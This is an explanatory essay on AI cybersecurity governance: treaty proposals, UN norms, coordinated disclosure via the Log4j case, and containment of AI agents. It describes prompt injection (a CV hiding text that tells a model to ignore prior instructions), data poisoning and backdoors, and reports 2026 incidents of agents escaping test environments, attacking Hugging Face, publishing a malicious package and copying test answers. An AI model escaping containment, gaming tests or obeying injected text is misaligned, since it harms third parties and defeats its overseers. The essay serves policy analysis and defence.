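# Could a Treaty Govern the Cybersecurity of AI Systems?

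## What AI security vulnerabilities are and what a treaty would cover

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, like other computer programs, have security vulnerabilities. These are weaknesses in a system's model, data, software or hosting that let someone make the system fail, leak information or act against its operator's intent. Companies in a few countries build the most capable systems, people almost everywhere use them, and an attack that starts in one country can do damage in another.

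Governments disagree about how to deal with this. The most demanding option is a treaty, a binding agreement between states under international law. It could set security standards for AI systems, require the disclosure of flaws and settle who is responsible for cross-border damage. States could instead rely on the non-binding rules of conduct they have already endorsed, on national laws with shared technical standards, or on agreements between a few states. They could also make no new agreement at all.

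### Three separate problems

The debate about AI and cybersecurity tends to conflate three problems with different causes. A treaty clause written for one may do nothing about the other two.

One problem is flaws in AI systems themselves. An attacker could hide an instruction in a document that a chatbot will later read, or copy a company's model from its servers.

Another kind of vulnerability is found in ordinary software, such as browsers, operating systems and hospital record systems. AI tools have become good at finding these flaws. Here AI is the tool, and the target may be code that is decades old. In 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations warned in an open letter that there might be only months left to strengthen defences, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. The signatories blamed familiar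 weaknesses such as old bugs, unpatched programs, weak authentication and excessive permissions. They also pointed out that the same AI tools help defenders find and fix them. Kumari, in *Another AI open letter arrives, but this one is different*, gives the example of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and a group of software, cloud and security companies use frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) to secure critical software.

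The remaining problem is AI agents that enter other people's systems themselves. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Hürriyet Daily News' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models got out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. It also reports that Anthropic later found that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests.

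In practice the three overlap. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote of the Hugging Face incident that agents could chain together vulnerabilities and stolen or exposed credentials, so the agents got in through ordinary weaknesses. Different people are still responsible for the remedies. A model's developer has to deal with flaws in the model. Flaws in ordinary software are the responsibility of its developers and everyone who runs it, most of whom have nothing to do with AI. The laboratory or company that runs an agent has to keep it inside its limits.

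### Weaknesses in AI systems and whether a patch can remove them

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. It leaves out failures that no attacker causes, such as plain inaccuracy, and a treaty could usefully do the same. A chatbot that gives wrong medical advice is a safety or quality problem, and becomes a security problem only if somebody made it do so. By the same reasoning, an agent that breaks into a stranger's server when nobody has manipulated it fits the usual idea of an AI vulnerability badly, which is one more reason to treat agents separately.

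Manipulated inputs are the best-known kind of attack. Researchers have altered stop signs so that an image recognition system mistakes them for speed limit signs. Dempsey (2021), in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, mentions a team that fooled three neural networks by changing a single pixel in each image. He also notes that an attack developed on one model may work on others, so a single discovery can concern several companies in several countries.

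The most common security vulnerability in language models is prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may do so. In a similar attack, SQL injection, someone types text into a web form and the database behind it runs that text as a command. Web developers can prevent this by writing database queries in a way that keeps commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore thinks that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection. They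 can limit the harm, for instance by withholding powerful tools from a model while it reads text from strangers.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker slips material into a model's training data to degrade the model or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is present. An organisation can also acquire these flaws through its supply chain, by building its product on a model that someone else has tampered with. Deleting the bad data does not undo what the model has already learned from it, so the developer usually has to train the model further or retrain it from an earlier point.

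Theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is a different kind of problem. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the victim can fix the flaw that let the thief in but cannot get the copy back. An attacker without access to the servers can sometimes partly reconstruct a model by sending it many queries and working backwards from the answers, which Vassilev and colleagues list as model extraction. Some developers publish their weights on purpose, and nobody can recall the copies of these open-weight models either if a serious flaw is discovered later.

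Lastly, every model sits inside ordinary software, such as web servers, code libraries, databases, and the connectors that let the model send an email or run a program. Flaws in these parts are the same as flaws in any other software, and a patch can remove them.

Specialists have disagreed for some years about how far AI vulnerabilities fit existing cybersecurity practice. Dempsey argued that because AI models are software, their vulnerabilities are in key ways a subset of cyber vulnerabilities, and that existing disclosure policies should cover them. Most participants at a July 2022 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center took a similar view. They thought organisations should experiment with extending their existing security processes to AI, and that lawmakers did not yet need to amend anti-hacking laws. Both positions predate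 the spread of language models that read outside documents and operate tools. They hold up well for reporting flaws, but David C's argument counts against them when it comes to repair, and Dempsey himself wrote that there was no silver bullet. SecurityWeek reported that NIST warned readers of an earlier edition of its catalogue that no foolproof protection existed.

### One ordinary flaw, from discovery to publication

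Most proposals for a duty to disclose are modelled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which whoever finds a vulnerability reports it privately to those who can fix it, and publication follows after an agreed time. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes five roles. A finder discovers the flaw, and a reporter, often the same person, notifies the vendor, who makes or maintains the product. A coordinator may help when many parties are involved or the vendor does not answer. Deployers are the organisations that run the product and have to install the fix.

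The Log4j flaw of 2021 shows how these people work and how the process can fail. Log4j is a free component that records what a program is doing. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit corporation, and developers have built it into thousands of products. In 2013 the maintainers accepted a new feature from a member of the public. Nobody noticed that if an attacker got a certain line of text into the log, the feature could make the computer fetch and run the attacker's code.

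The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by a panel of US officials and industry experts, describes what happened next. On 24 November 2021 a security engineer at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, emailed Apache to describe the flaw, point to the faulty code and provide a working demonstration. Apache examined the report and began to review a fix by 29 November. It decided that a formal embargo, during which everyone involved keeps the details secret, was impractical for such a widely used component, and its developers discussed the fix on a public website. They added the fix to the source code on 5 December and posted a trial version the next day.

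On 9 December the same engineer wrote again, because people were discussing the flaw on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service. A Chinese security company had posted a partly obscured picture of an attack. The Board thought it reasonable to suppose that the company, or someone connected with it, had worked out the flaw from Apache's trial version, but could not confirm this. On 10 December, earlier than planned, Apache released the repaired version and published the flaw's CVE identifier, a catalogue number that defenders everywhere use to identify the flaw. Apache could assign the number itself because the CVE programme authorises it to do so; a reporter whose vendor lacks that authority asks another authorised organisation. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a public statement the same day and a week later gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to deal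 with the flaw.

The deployers' part came next and was by far the largest. There was no list of the products that contained Log4j, so organisations first had to find it in their own systems. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours on the work. Five days after the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second to exploit the flaw, although there were ultimately fewer attacks than many experts had predicted.

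CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British partners, recommends that vendors agree with the researcher on a period for repairing a flaw. It also warns that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the flaw independently, and that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak. AI makes it harder to balance time for repair against the risks of waiting. CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release "Best Practices" Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* links the guide to the prospect of attackers discovering flaws at machine speed, while many organisations still offer researchers no clear way to report one.

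A zero-day is a vulnerability that the people who could fix it do not yet know about, so they have had zero days to work on it. By this definition, the Log4j flaw was a zero-day until the engineer's email of 24 November. Verdict and other outlets still called it a zero-day after it was made public, because journalists and security companies often use the term for any flaw that attackers can exploit before a patch is ready. The strict definition matters more for a treaty. Anyone who holds a zero-day can enter systems whose owners have no patch to install, which is why criminals pay for zero-days and intelligence agencies keep some secret. Under a duty to disclose, governments would have to give up that advantage.

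### Treaties, norms, standards and laws

Four kinds of instrument come up throughout the debate. They can contain identical rules but differ in whom they bind and what happens after a breach.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The states that ratify it; companies only through the laws those states then pass | Other parties can demand that the state stop and make good the harm, go to a court or arbitrator if the treaty provides for one, or take lawful countermeasures |
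| Voluntary norm | Nobody in law; the states that endorsed it have made a political commitment | Criticism, public blame, loss of trust |
| Technical standard | Nobody, until a law, a regulator or a contract requires it | A lost certificate or customer; a legal penalty only where a law refers to the standard |
| National law | People, companies and public bodies within the state's jurisdiction, often including foreign firms that sell there | Orders, fines, lawsuits, sometimes prosecution |

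A vulnerability disclosure policy, a public notice telling researchers how to report a flaw, exists in several of these forms. An international standard, ISO/IEC 29147, describes good practice for disclosure. The 2026 guide by CISA and its partners is advice, which TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox* calls "a recommended process". CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* makes such a policy compulsory, but only for US federal civilian agencies. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, as CISA and its partners summarise it, requires every supplier operating in the Union to have one. NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, by contrast, is for voluntary use and does not have the force of law, as Vassilev and colleagues state in a footnote.

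An accord signed by companies is not a treaty, even if one government takes part, because companies cannot make treaties and no second state is a party. In September 2026, for example, six AI and chip companies signed an accord at the White House on voluntary safety measures, with no formal enforcement mechanism.

Since private companies build most frontier models, a treaty on AI security would work indirectly. Each government would promise the others to impose certain duties on the companies in its territory, and would have to pass and enforce laws to do so. A government could therefore break the treaty without anyone intending it, because its parliament failed to act.

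### What a treaty might contain

Proposals differ a good deal in detail, but their contents fall under five headings.

1. A security baseline sets the minimum protective measures that every covered AI system must have. It might require developers to guard model weights, to limit what a model can do while it handles untrusted text, and to test dangerous models in isolation. Raw material exists, such as the baseline requirements for AI systems published by ETSI, a European standards body. The drafters would have to decide which systems count as covered, and how to revise the list as attacks change.

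2. A duty to disclose vulnerabilities requires those who find a flaw to report it. Much depends on who receives the report. If it goes to the vendor, the outcome is a repair. If it goes to a government first, that government may learn of usable flaws before anyone has fixed them, a concern that the Cyber Safety Review Board raised about China's disclosure laws. (In the Log4j case, by the Chinese government's own account, Alibaba informed the ministry on 13 December, after the patch was out.) The duty could also extend to flaws that states have found for themselves.

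3. Notice of incidents concerns things that have already happened, where disclosure concerns weaknesses that perhaps nobody has used. The Board found no authoritative source on how often attackers had exploited Log4j, because many organisations did not collect the information and reporting was largely voluntary. A treaty could oblige states to warn one another and to keep a common record.

4. Inspection gives someone from outside the means to check whether a state and its companies do what they have promised. It is the most intrusive form of verification, the general word for the ways in which parties to an agreement check on each other. Inspectors might examine documents, test a model, or visit the place where it runs.

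5. Responsibility for damage settles which state answers, and who pays, when an AI system operated from one country harms computers in another. It could cover attacks that people carry out with AI as well as intrusions by agents that nobody instructed to attack.

Few proposals contain all five. According to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called in October 2026 for an international body to oversee containment standards and a registry of serious incidents. They also called for independent oversight of models capable of cyberattacks. Their proposal covers a baseline for one class of models, notice of incidents, and part of inspection, and it mainly addresses agents that escape containment. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award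 with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and has argued that the incidents of 2026 were mainly engineering failures. His view is compatible with a baseline, since minimum standards usually address engineering failures, but it weakens the case for a new international body to oversee those standards.

### Three tests of feasibility

Whether such a treaty is feasible depends on three separate tests, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

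States would have to sign the treaty and, in practice, ratify it, because signing a multilateral treaty usually settles only the text, and many treaties take effect only after a set number of states have ratified them. Which states join matters more here than how many, because a treaty with a hundred members but without the United States or China would leave out the home countries of most frontier model developers.

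Governments that sign would then have to comply. A government may cheat, or it may lack the inspectors, laws or control over its companies needed to comply. The first two tests conflict because vague duties and weak inspection make a treaty easier to sign but also easier to ignore.

Compliance would also have to improve security, which does not follow from the other two conditions. States might sign and easily obey a rule that every flaw be reported to a central office within two days, but the rule would make the world less safe if spies could break into the office and steal its records of unrepaired flaws. The Log4j case shows a milder problem. The Board concluded that the researchers had followed accepted practice for coordinated disclosure and that Apache had recognised the danger and produced an upgrade, yet it expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.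 A treaty requiring everything the engineer and Apache did would have done little to shorten that period, because most of the delay came from organisations that had to find and replace the component in their own systems.

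## The case for a binding treaty

Advocates of a treaty start from the question of who pays for insecurity. Their argument has four steps.

1. An insecure AI system in one country exposes people in other countries.
2. The state that hosts the system bears only part of the cost of its insecurity, so it has too little reason to demand better.
3. Companies and governments have promised voluntarily to do better and have not kept those promises.
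4. States therefore need duties that bind them in law and that apply to all of them at once.

The first three steps are empirical claims, but the fourth is a judgement about remedies, so somebody could accept the first three and still prefer national laws to a treaty.

### The argument from shared exposure

The incidents of 2026 are the main evidence for the first step. During a test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers download code. The package reached 15 systems before it was removed, according to Infocom, a Greek technology publication. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the limits of a test environment and copied the test's answers from GitHub, an American code-sharing site. Errors like these can easily spread between countries because programmers everywhere use the same few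 libraries and hosting sites. There is less evidence of actual damage abroad. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* describes as a New York-based company, so the developer and the victim were both American.

Open-weight models are a more lasting source of exposure, because published copies stay in circulation. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of such models, notes that users can remove the models' safeguards through further training or get around them with certain prompts. The report compares the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and finds large differences in safety practice, with no commonly adopted standards. A country with strict rules therefore remains exposed to models published under laxer rules elsewhere.

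The second step in the argument concerns externalities, which are costs that fall on someone other than the person who causes them. Suppose a safeguard would cost a country's AI companies $10 million a year and prevent $50 million of damage, of which only $5 million would have fallen at home. The world would gain $40 million, but a government that counts only the effects on its own citizens sees a loss of $5 million and does nothing. If every country is in this position and reasons the same way, each ends up worse off than if all had adopted the safeguard. A treaty can make the safeguard worthwhile for each government, because each accepts the cost in exchange for the others doing the same.

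The result depends on how much of the damage from a country's weak security occurs within that country. The United States hosts many of the leading laboratories and many of the likely targets, so it probably suffers a larger share of the damage from its own weak security than a small country would. The argument is therefore weaker when applied to the United States, the state whose participation matters most.

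Some evidence suggests that companies underinvest in security. In the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AI Cyber Global Risk* (2026), participants worried that security at frontier AI companies lagged behind the growing strategic value of their model weights. They said many laboratories still protected themselves more like universities or start-ups. This fits the second step but does not prove it, since a company may neglect security simply because it is in a hurry.

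The third step is the weakest as it stands. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that many existing initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles. It is hard to show that anyone has broken a promise that vague. The newest promises are also too recent to judge. Companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, after the summer's break-ins. In November, governments and AI companies backed the Paris Call for AI Security, which covers independent evaluation and better incident reporting. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or sanctions. A more defensible third step would be that the promises are too loose to enforce.

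Although national law could be the remedy, Scholefield and colleagues report three reasons why researchers prefer international agreements. Checking compliance will probably require cooperation because the supply chain for AI hardware is global, the harms cannot be kept within one jurisdiction, and, without an agreement, competition between states could lead them to neglect safety. The fourth step relies mainly on the last reason, which explains why a government that wants strict rules may still not pass them, because its companies would bear costs that foreign rivals escape. The international lawyers Koh and Walton (2026) also argue, in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, that technology executives' warnings require urgent international legal efforts.

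### The scientists' letter of October 2026

The proposal closest to the incidents of 2026 is *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which Hinton, Bengio and several hundred others signed. Reported totals differ because people kept signing. An early list on the letter's page had 420 names, dpa-AFX reported 463, and Infocom later reported 499.

The signatories say the break-ins can be seen as an irresponsible lapse in ordinary security practice that better test environments would have prevented, or as a failure of alignment, the effort to make models behave predictably and as their developers intend. They think both security and alignment need work, and they make three recommendations.

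The first recommendation is that organisations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable models should immediately adopt containment systems that give a high degree of assurance, starting by airgapping the models (disconnecting them from the internet). They can do this without government action.

The second is an international body, set up in consultation with governments and experts in AI and cybersecurity. Airgapping is safe but restrictive, because much of the work people want from a model requires internet access. The body would therefore standardise methods of alignment and containment that allow models more outside access. It would also record and track containment failures.

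Under the third recommendation, organisations must report to this body every security incident involving a containment failure, and the details must eventually become public.

The letter asks for a body but does not say which instrument would create it, who would belong to it or what would happen to a company that concealed an incident. A treaty could create the body, but so could a UN resolution or an agreement among standards organisations. The letter's strongest link to the case for a treaty is the word "must" in its third recommendation. Companies would be bound to report only where national law required it, and only a treaty would oblige every participating state to pass such a law.

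Press coverage also said that the signatories demanded independent oversight and considered voluntary commitments insufficient, but neither point appears in the letter. At least one signatory, Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, has a fairly modest idea of what the body would involve. He compared it to the way the aviation industry studies accidents so that all airlines can learn from them. He added that countries could cooperate on reporting without sharing one regulatory system, as Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) reported.

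Politicians have made related suggestions that also leave the legal form open. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has floated an international "technology stability board". It would regulate testing, evaluation and release, which goes well beyond the letter, and would include incident reporting, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026). In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on states to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He wants it within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Such a framework could be a treaty or another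 declaration. Supporters of an earlier appeal for global "red lines" were more explicit, suggesting that countries first draft limits, scientists then publish verifiable standards, international forums endorse them, and countries finally negotiate a binding treaty, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*.

### A treaty based on computing power

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would set a threshold for the computation used to train a model. Developers who wanted to exceed it would have to accept audits of the model and of their organisation's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could halt development if it found the risks unacceptable.

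The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a US executive order under President Biden required reports above 10²⁶. Most of the proposals for international agreements that Scholefield and colleagues review are stricter. Their thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold difference.

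Computation has practical advantages as a trigger. More of it tends to produce a more capable model, and it is easier to detect and count than a model's abilities because it depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain. But the link between computation and capability is an observed pattern that may not always hold, and better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Drafters would therefore have to keep revising the threshold. Under one proposal, states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to do so, while Heim and Koessler, cited in the review, suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months.

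The threshold fits some of these security problems much better than others. It is well suited to preventing the theft of model weights, since the largest models are the most valuable to steal and an audit of information security would examine how well a laboratory guards them. It is also suited to containing agents that break out of tests, to the extent that the most capable models are the most likely to succeed. It does little about prompt injection, which works on small models too, and it would not cover the old bugs in ordinary software that attackers find with AI.

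The audits are a further difficulty because, as Scholefield and colleagues concede, evaluating models is an immature science, and rewording a prompt can change the result considerably. The UK's institute has said that its evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. A power to halt development therefore depends on who carries the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil, who have drafted a treaty of their own, want developers to provide positive evidence of safety. Another researcher, Righetti, assumes that policymakers will need proof of danger, and recommends tests that would convince them and the public beyond doubt. For cyberattacks, the break-ins of 2026 come close to such proof, because the models entered real companies' systems.

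Outside verification is a separate problem, though some lawyers are optimistic about it. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that states can constrain frontier development in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit.

### A framework convention with protocols

A common objection to any treaty on AI is that the technology will have changed by the time the treaty takes effect. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas examine the framework convention, a type of treaty that could meet this objection. States first agree on a text that sets general obligations and leaves much of the detail open. They then add later agreements, called protocols, that set out specific duties and the means of carrying them out. The usual alternative is a series of separate treaties, each on one issue, with no arrangement for developing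 them further.

The ozone treaties are the standard example. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, states agreed in general terms to protect the ozone layer and to cooperate on research. Two years later the Montreal Protocol set limits on particular chemicals, and its parties have since tightened those limits.

For AI security, states might first ratify a convention in which they promised to cooperate and meet regularly. Once enough of them could agree on reporting incidents, they would negotiate a protocol on which incidents to report, to whom and how quickly. Another protocol might cover the protection of model weights. Technical details, such as a computation threshold or a list of approved containment methods, could go into an annex that the parties could change without asking every parliament to ratify again.

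Only some parts of a treaty go out of date. A duty to warn other states about an escaped agent would still make sense after several generations of models, whereas a list of containment methods might need changes within months. A convention with separate protocols can keep the duty in the convention, which is slow to change, and the list in a protocol, which is quicker to change. This design helps less with delay at the start, because states have to ratify the convention before any protocol can bind them, and each protocol then needs its own ratification.

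A state could also join the convention, take credit for doing so and refuse every protocol. Villalobos and Maas accept that many framework conventions have been ineffective. They propose a convention with a wide scope that also contains specific obligations from the start on issues where states already agree. They conclude that this may be the most tractable option, though an imperfect one.

Judging by the proposals of 2026, incident notification would be the best candidate for one of those early obligations. The scientists, Guterres and the supporters of the Paris Call all ask for some form of it. A duty on governments to disclose the vulnerabilities they hold would have to wait, because the states whose signatures the convention needs would lose a secret advantage.

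States already concluded a framework convention on AI under the Council of Europe in 2024. This shows that governments will sign a binding text on AI, but the convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it is little evidence of whether they would accept security duties.

### Russia's call for binding rules

Russia is the most prominent government in favour of binding rules, and its proposals cover information and communications technology in general. They are being discussed in the Global Mechanism, the permanent UN body on the security of that technology, which held its first plenary session in July 2026. Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* reported that Russia and some other countries want new rules to be legally binding, while most Western states prefer voluntary ones.

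The Russian delegate said the greatest danger is the use of this technology to undermine the sovereignty of states, violate their territorial integrity and interfere in their internal affairs. He named four threats he wanted on the agenda.

- The "militarisation of the private sector", by which he meant that large technology companies work as contractors for intelligence services and armed forces.
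- The offensive use of technology, which a number of states now openly include in their doctrines.
- Undeclared malicious capabilities, meaning hidden functions that developers build into software or hardware for intelligence services without telling the users.
- Low-orbit satellite communications, which he said certain countries use to incite protests abroad and to support armed conflict.

NAIIS (2026), a Russian information security association that takes part in the Global Mechanism's meetings, wants the forum to move towards additional binding obligations that take account of the concept of a UN Convention on International Information Security. It thinks these obligations could help protect supply chains and prevent the spread of malicious software and hardware. The Russian delegation also wants to improve the UN's directory of national contact points, which governments can use to reach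 each other about security matters.

Hidden functions are the item on Russia's list most relevant to the security of AI systems. A backdoor that a developer planted in a model on behalf of an intelligence service would fit the Russian description exactly. The other three items mostly concern the conduct of governments and the companies that work for them, and would apply in much the same way without language models.

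### Where the proposals overlap and conflict

The table compares three proposals with the five parts a treaty might have. It leaves out the framework convention because that is a method for building a treaty, and any of the five parts could become a protocol to it.

| Part of a treaty | Scientists' letter | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Russia's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security baseline | Yes, on the containment of cyber-capable models | Yes, through audits above a computation threshold | Not among the stated aims |
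| Duty to disclose vulnerabilities | No | Not among the main provisions | In part, on functions hidden deliberately |
| Notice of incidents | Yes, compulsory and eventually public | Not among the main provisions | In part, through national contact points |
| Inspection | No | Yes, with a power to halt development | Not among the stated aims |
| Responsibility for damage | No | Not among the main provisions | In part, by settling disputes over attacks |

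None of the three would require anyone who finds an accidental flaw, such as the one in Log4j, to report it to those who can fix it. None specifies who must pay when an AI system damages computers abroad. Reporting flaws and assigning liability are two of the most common reasons for wanting a treaty, so its advocates still need to draft provisions for both.

The proposals also address different problems. The scientists are concerned with accidents in which a laboratory loses control of a model it is testing, while Russia is concerned with hostile acts by governments. A treaty could satisfy Russia completely without covering AI companies' test environments, and one that satisfied the scientists would not cover satellites or military doctrine. So although both camps would like stronger international arrangements, they do not necessarily support the same treaty.

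Openness is another point of conflict. The scientists want containment failures made public so that all researchers can learn from them, and they want a wide range of experts to help design the body. At the Global Mechanism, Russia blocked some non-governmental organisations whose past statements it considered politicised, although European states also turned down some Russian ones. Governments that cannot agree on which experts may attend a meeting would struggle to agree on who should run a public register of security failures.

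The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would have a similar problem with its auditors. The safety institutes that Scholefield and colleagues list are in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore and Canada. Russia already regards Western technology companies as part of their home countries' military establishments, and it would hardly treat these governments' institutes as neutral inspectors of a Russian laboratory. China would have to decide whether to let them halt work at companies such as Moonshot AI, and the United States would have to decide whether to let a network that includes foreign governments halt work at OpenAI.

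## The case for carrying out the voluntary UN norms

UN member states have endorsed eleven voluntary norms on the use of information and communications technology (ICT), the UN's term for computers, networks and software. One norm covers supply chain integrity and another covers vulnerability reporting, both of which a treaty on AI security would have to regulate. Most Western governments therefore think that the rules already exist and now need to be applied.

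Many smaller states agree. In the debate of 21 July 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), Tonga said on behalf of the Pacific Islands Forum that the priority must be to carry out the existing norms. Colombia, Nigeria and Malaysia took the same position. Their reasons are mostly practical. The Pacific island state of Kiribati has a young computer emergency response team and is identifying its critical infrastructure for the first time. Its delegate said it had neither the experts nor the time to renegotiate what states had already agreed. A treaty would not by itself give a government the staff it needs to handle vulnerability reports.

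Brazil added that the norms had lasted because they address actions rather than particular technologies. If so, they already apply to AI and don't need a separate AI version. Israel argued that states do not yet agree on the key concepts, so treaty talks would be premature and would use up goodwill that the forum needs for other work. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*, a guide to the negotiations, reports that most countries oppose a new binding instrument, which they think would cause confusion and set back international security.

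### From expert groups to a permanent forum

Russia brought information security to the UN in 1998 with a draft resolution in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. From 2004 the Assembly convened six Groups of Governmental Experts in turn, each with a limited number of states. The group of 2014–2015, whose twenty members included the United States, China and Russia, wrote the eleven norms, and the General Assembly then endorsed its report by consensus. In shortened form, and with the letters that diplomats still use for them, the norms are that states should:

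- (a) cooperate to make the use of ICT more stable and secure;
- (b) consider all relevant information after an incident, including the difficulty of finding out who was behind it;
- (c) not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts;
- (d) help each other to prosecute terrorist and criminal use of ICT;
- (e) respect human rights online, including privacy;
- (f) not damage critical infrastructure that serves the public;
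- (g) protect their own critical infrastructure;
- (h) respond to requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack;
- (i) protect the integrity of the supply chain;
- (j) encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities;
- (k) not harm other states' emergency response teams or use their own for attacks.

Disagreement about who should write the rules then split the process in two. Between 2018 and 2021, a sixth expert group worked alongside an Open-Ended Working Group that any state could join. Both adopted reports by consensus in 2021, and the expert group's report added guidance on how to apply each norm. Running two sets of talks strained small delegations in particular, which contributed to calls for a single forum, according to *Unpacking United Nations OEWG on ICT 7 Regular Institutional Dialogue* (2026) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.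 According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, a second working group ended its work in July 2025 by agreeing to set up the Global Mechanism, and the General Assembly endorsed the agreement in resolution 80/16.

The Global Mechanism has no end date. It works in five-year cycles, with yearly plenary sessions and thematic groups in the first four years and a review conference in the fifth. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* notes that the earlier groups produced agreed texts partly because their mandates were about to expire, a pressure the permanent forum lacks. The Mechanism also decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

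The consensus rule gives advocates of the existing norms a good argument, because a state can start applying those norms now, whereas every government must agree to a new one. But the same rule slows the work of applying them. In 2025 the working group did not adopt a draft checklist of practical actions for each norm, because several states doubted that one list could suit every region and country. The draft went to the Global Mechanism for further discussion.

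### What two norms would require after a flaw in an AI model

Under norm (i), states should "take reasonable steps to ensure the integrity of the supply chain" so that people can trust the products they use. They should also try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and "the use of harmful hidden functions". In AI, the supply chain includes training data, the published models that other companies build on, and the code libraries used with them.

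Under norm (j), states should "encourage responsible reporting of ICT vulnerabilities" and share information about "available remedies", which amounts to coordinated disclosure. Neither norm mentions AI, but a language model is software, so its weaknesses fall within the ordinary meaning of both.

Suppose a company in one state (the home state) runs a model that thousands of businesses abroad have built into their products. A foreign researcher discovers that text hidden in a shared document can make the model send a user's files to an outsider, and reports the flaw to the company.

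Under the reporting norm, the home state should make such reports easy and legally safe before the researcher writes. In July, Italy named the two usual ways to do this: procedures for coordinated disclosure and clear legal safeguards for researchers who act in good faith. In this case the researcher's own state needs those safeguards too, because its anti-hacking law may also apply.

Once the company receives the report, the norm has less force, because it addresses states and does not oblige the company to tell its government, its customers or anyone else. The home state can impose that duty by law or just publish advice, since either would count as encouragement. If the state's emergency response team learns of the flaw, it should share the remedy with its counterparts abroad. It could use the UN's directory of national contact points, although Digital Watch reports that states disagree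 about how useful the directory is in its current form.

The phrase "available remedies" describes a patch better than it describes what can be done about this flaw. The company can reduce the danger by restricting the model's tools, and the home state can share that advice. But if David C is right, developers may never eliminate prompt injection itself. The norm doesn't specify when a government should warn others about a flaw that nobody can fully repair, and an early warning would help attackers as well as users.

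The supply-chain norm would matter more if the cause were a backdoor planted in the training data. Businesses that built on the model would need to know which versions the tampering affected, and could find out only if the company had kept records of its data and components. Reasonable steps by the home state might include requiring such records, certifying products or buying only from suppliers that keep them. If the state's own intelligence service had asked for the backdoor, the state would be acting directly against the clause on hidden functions.

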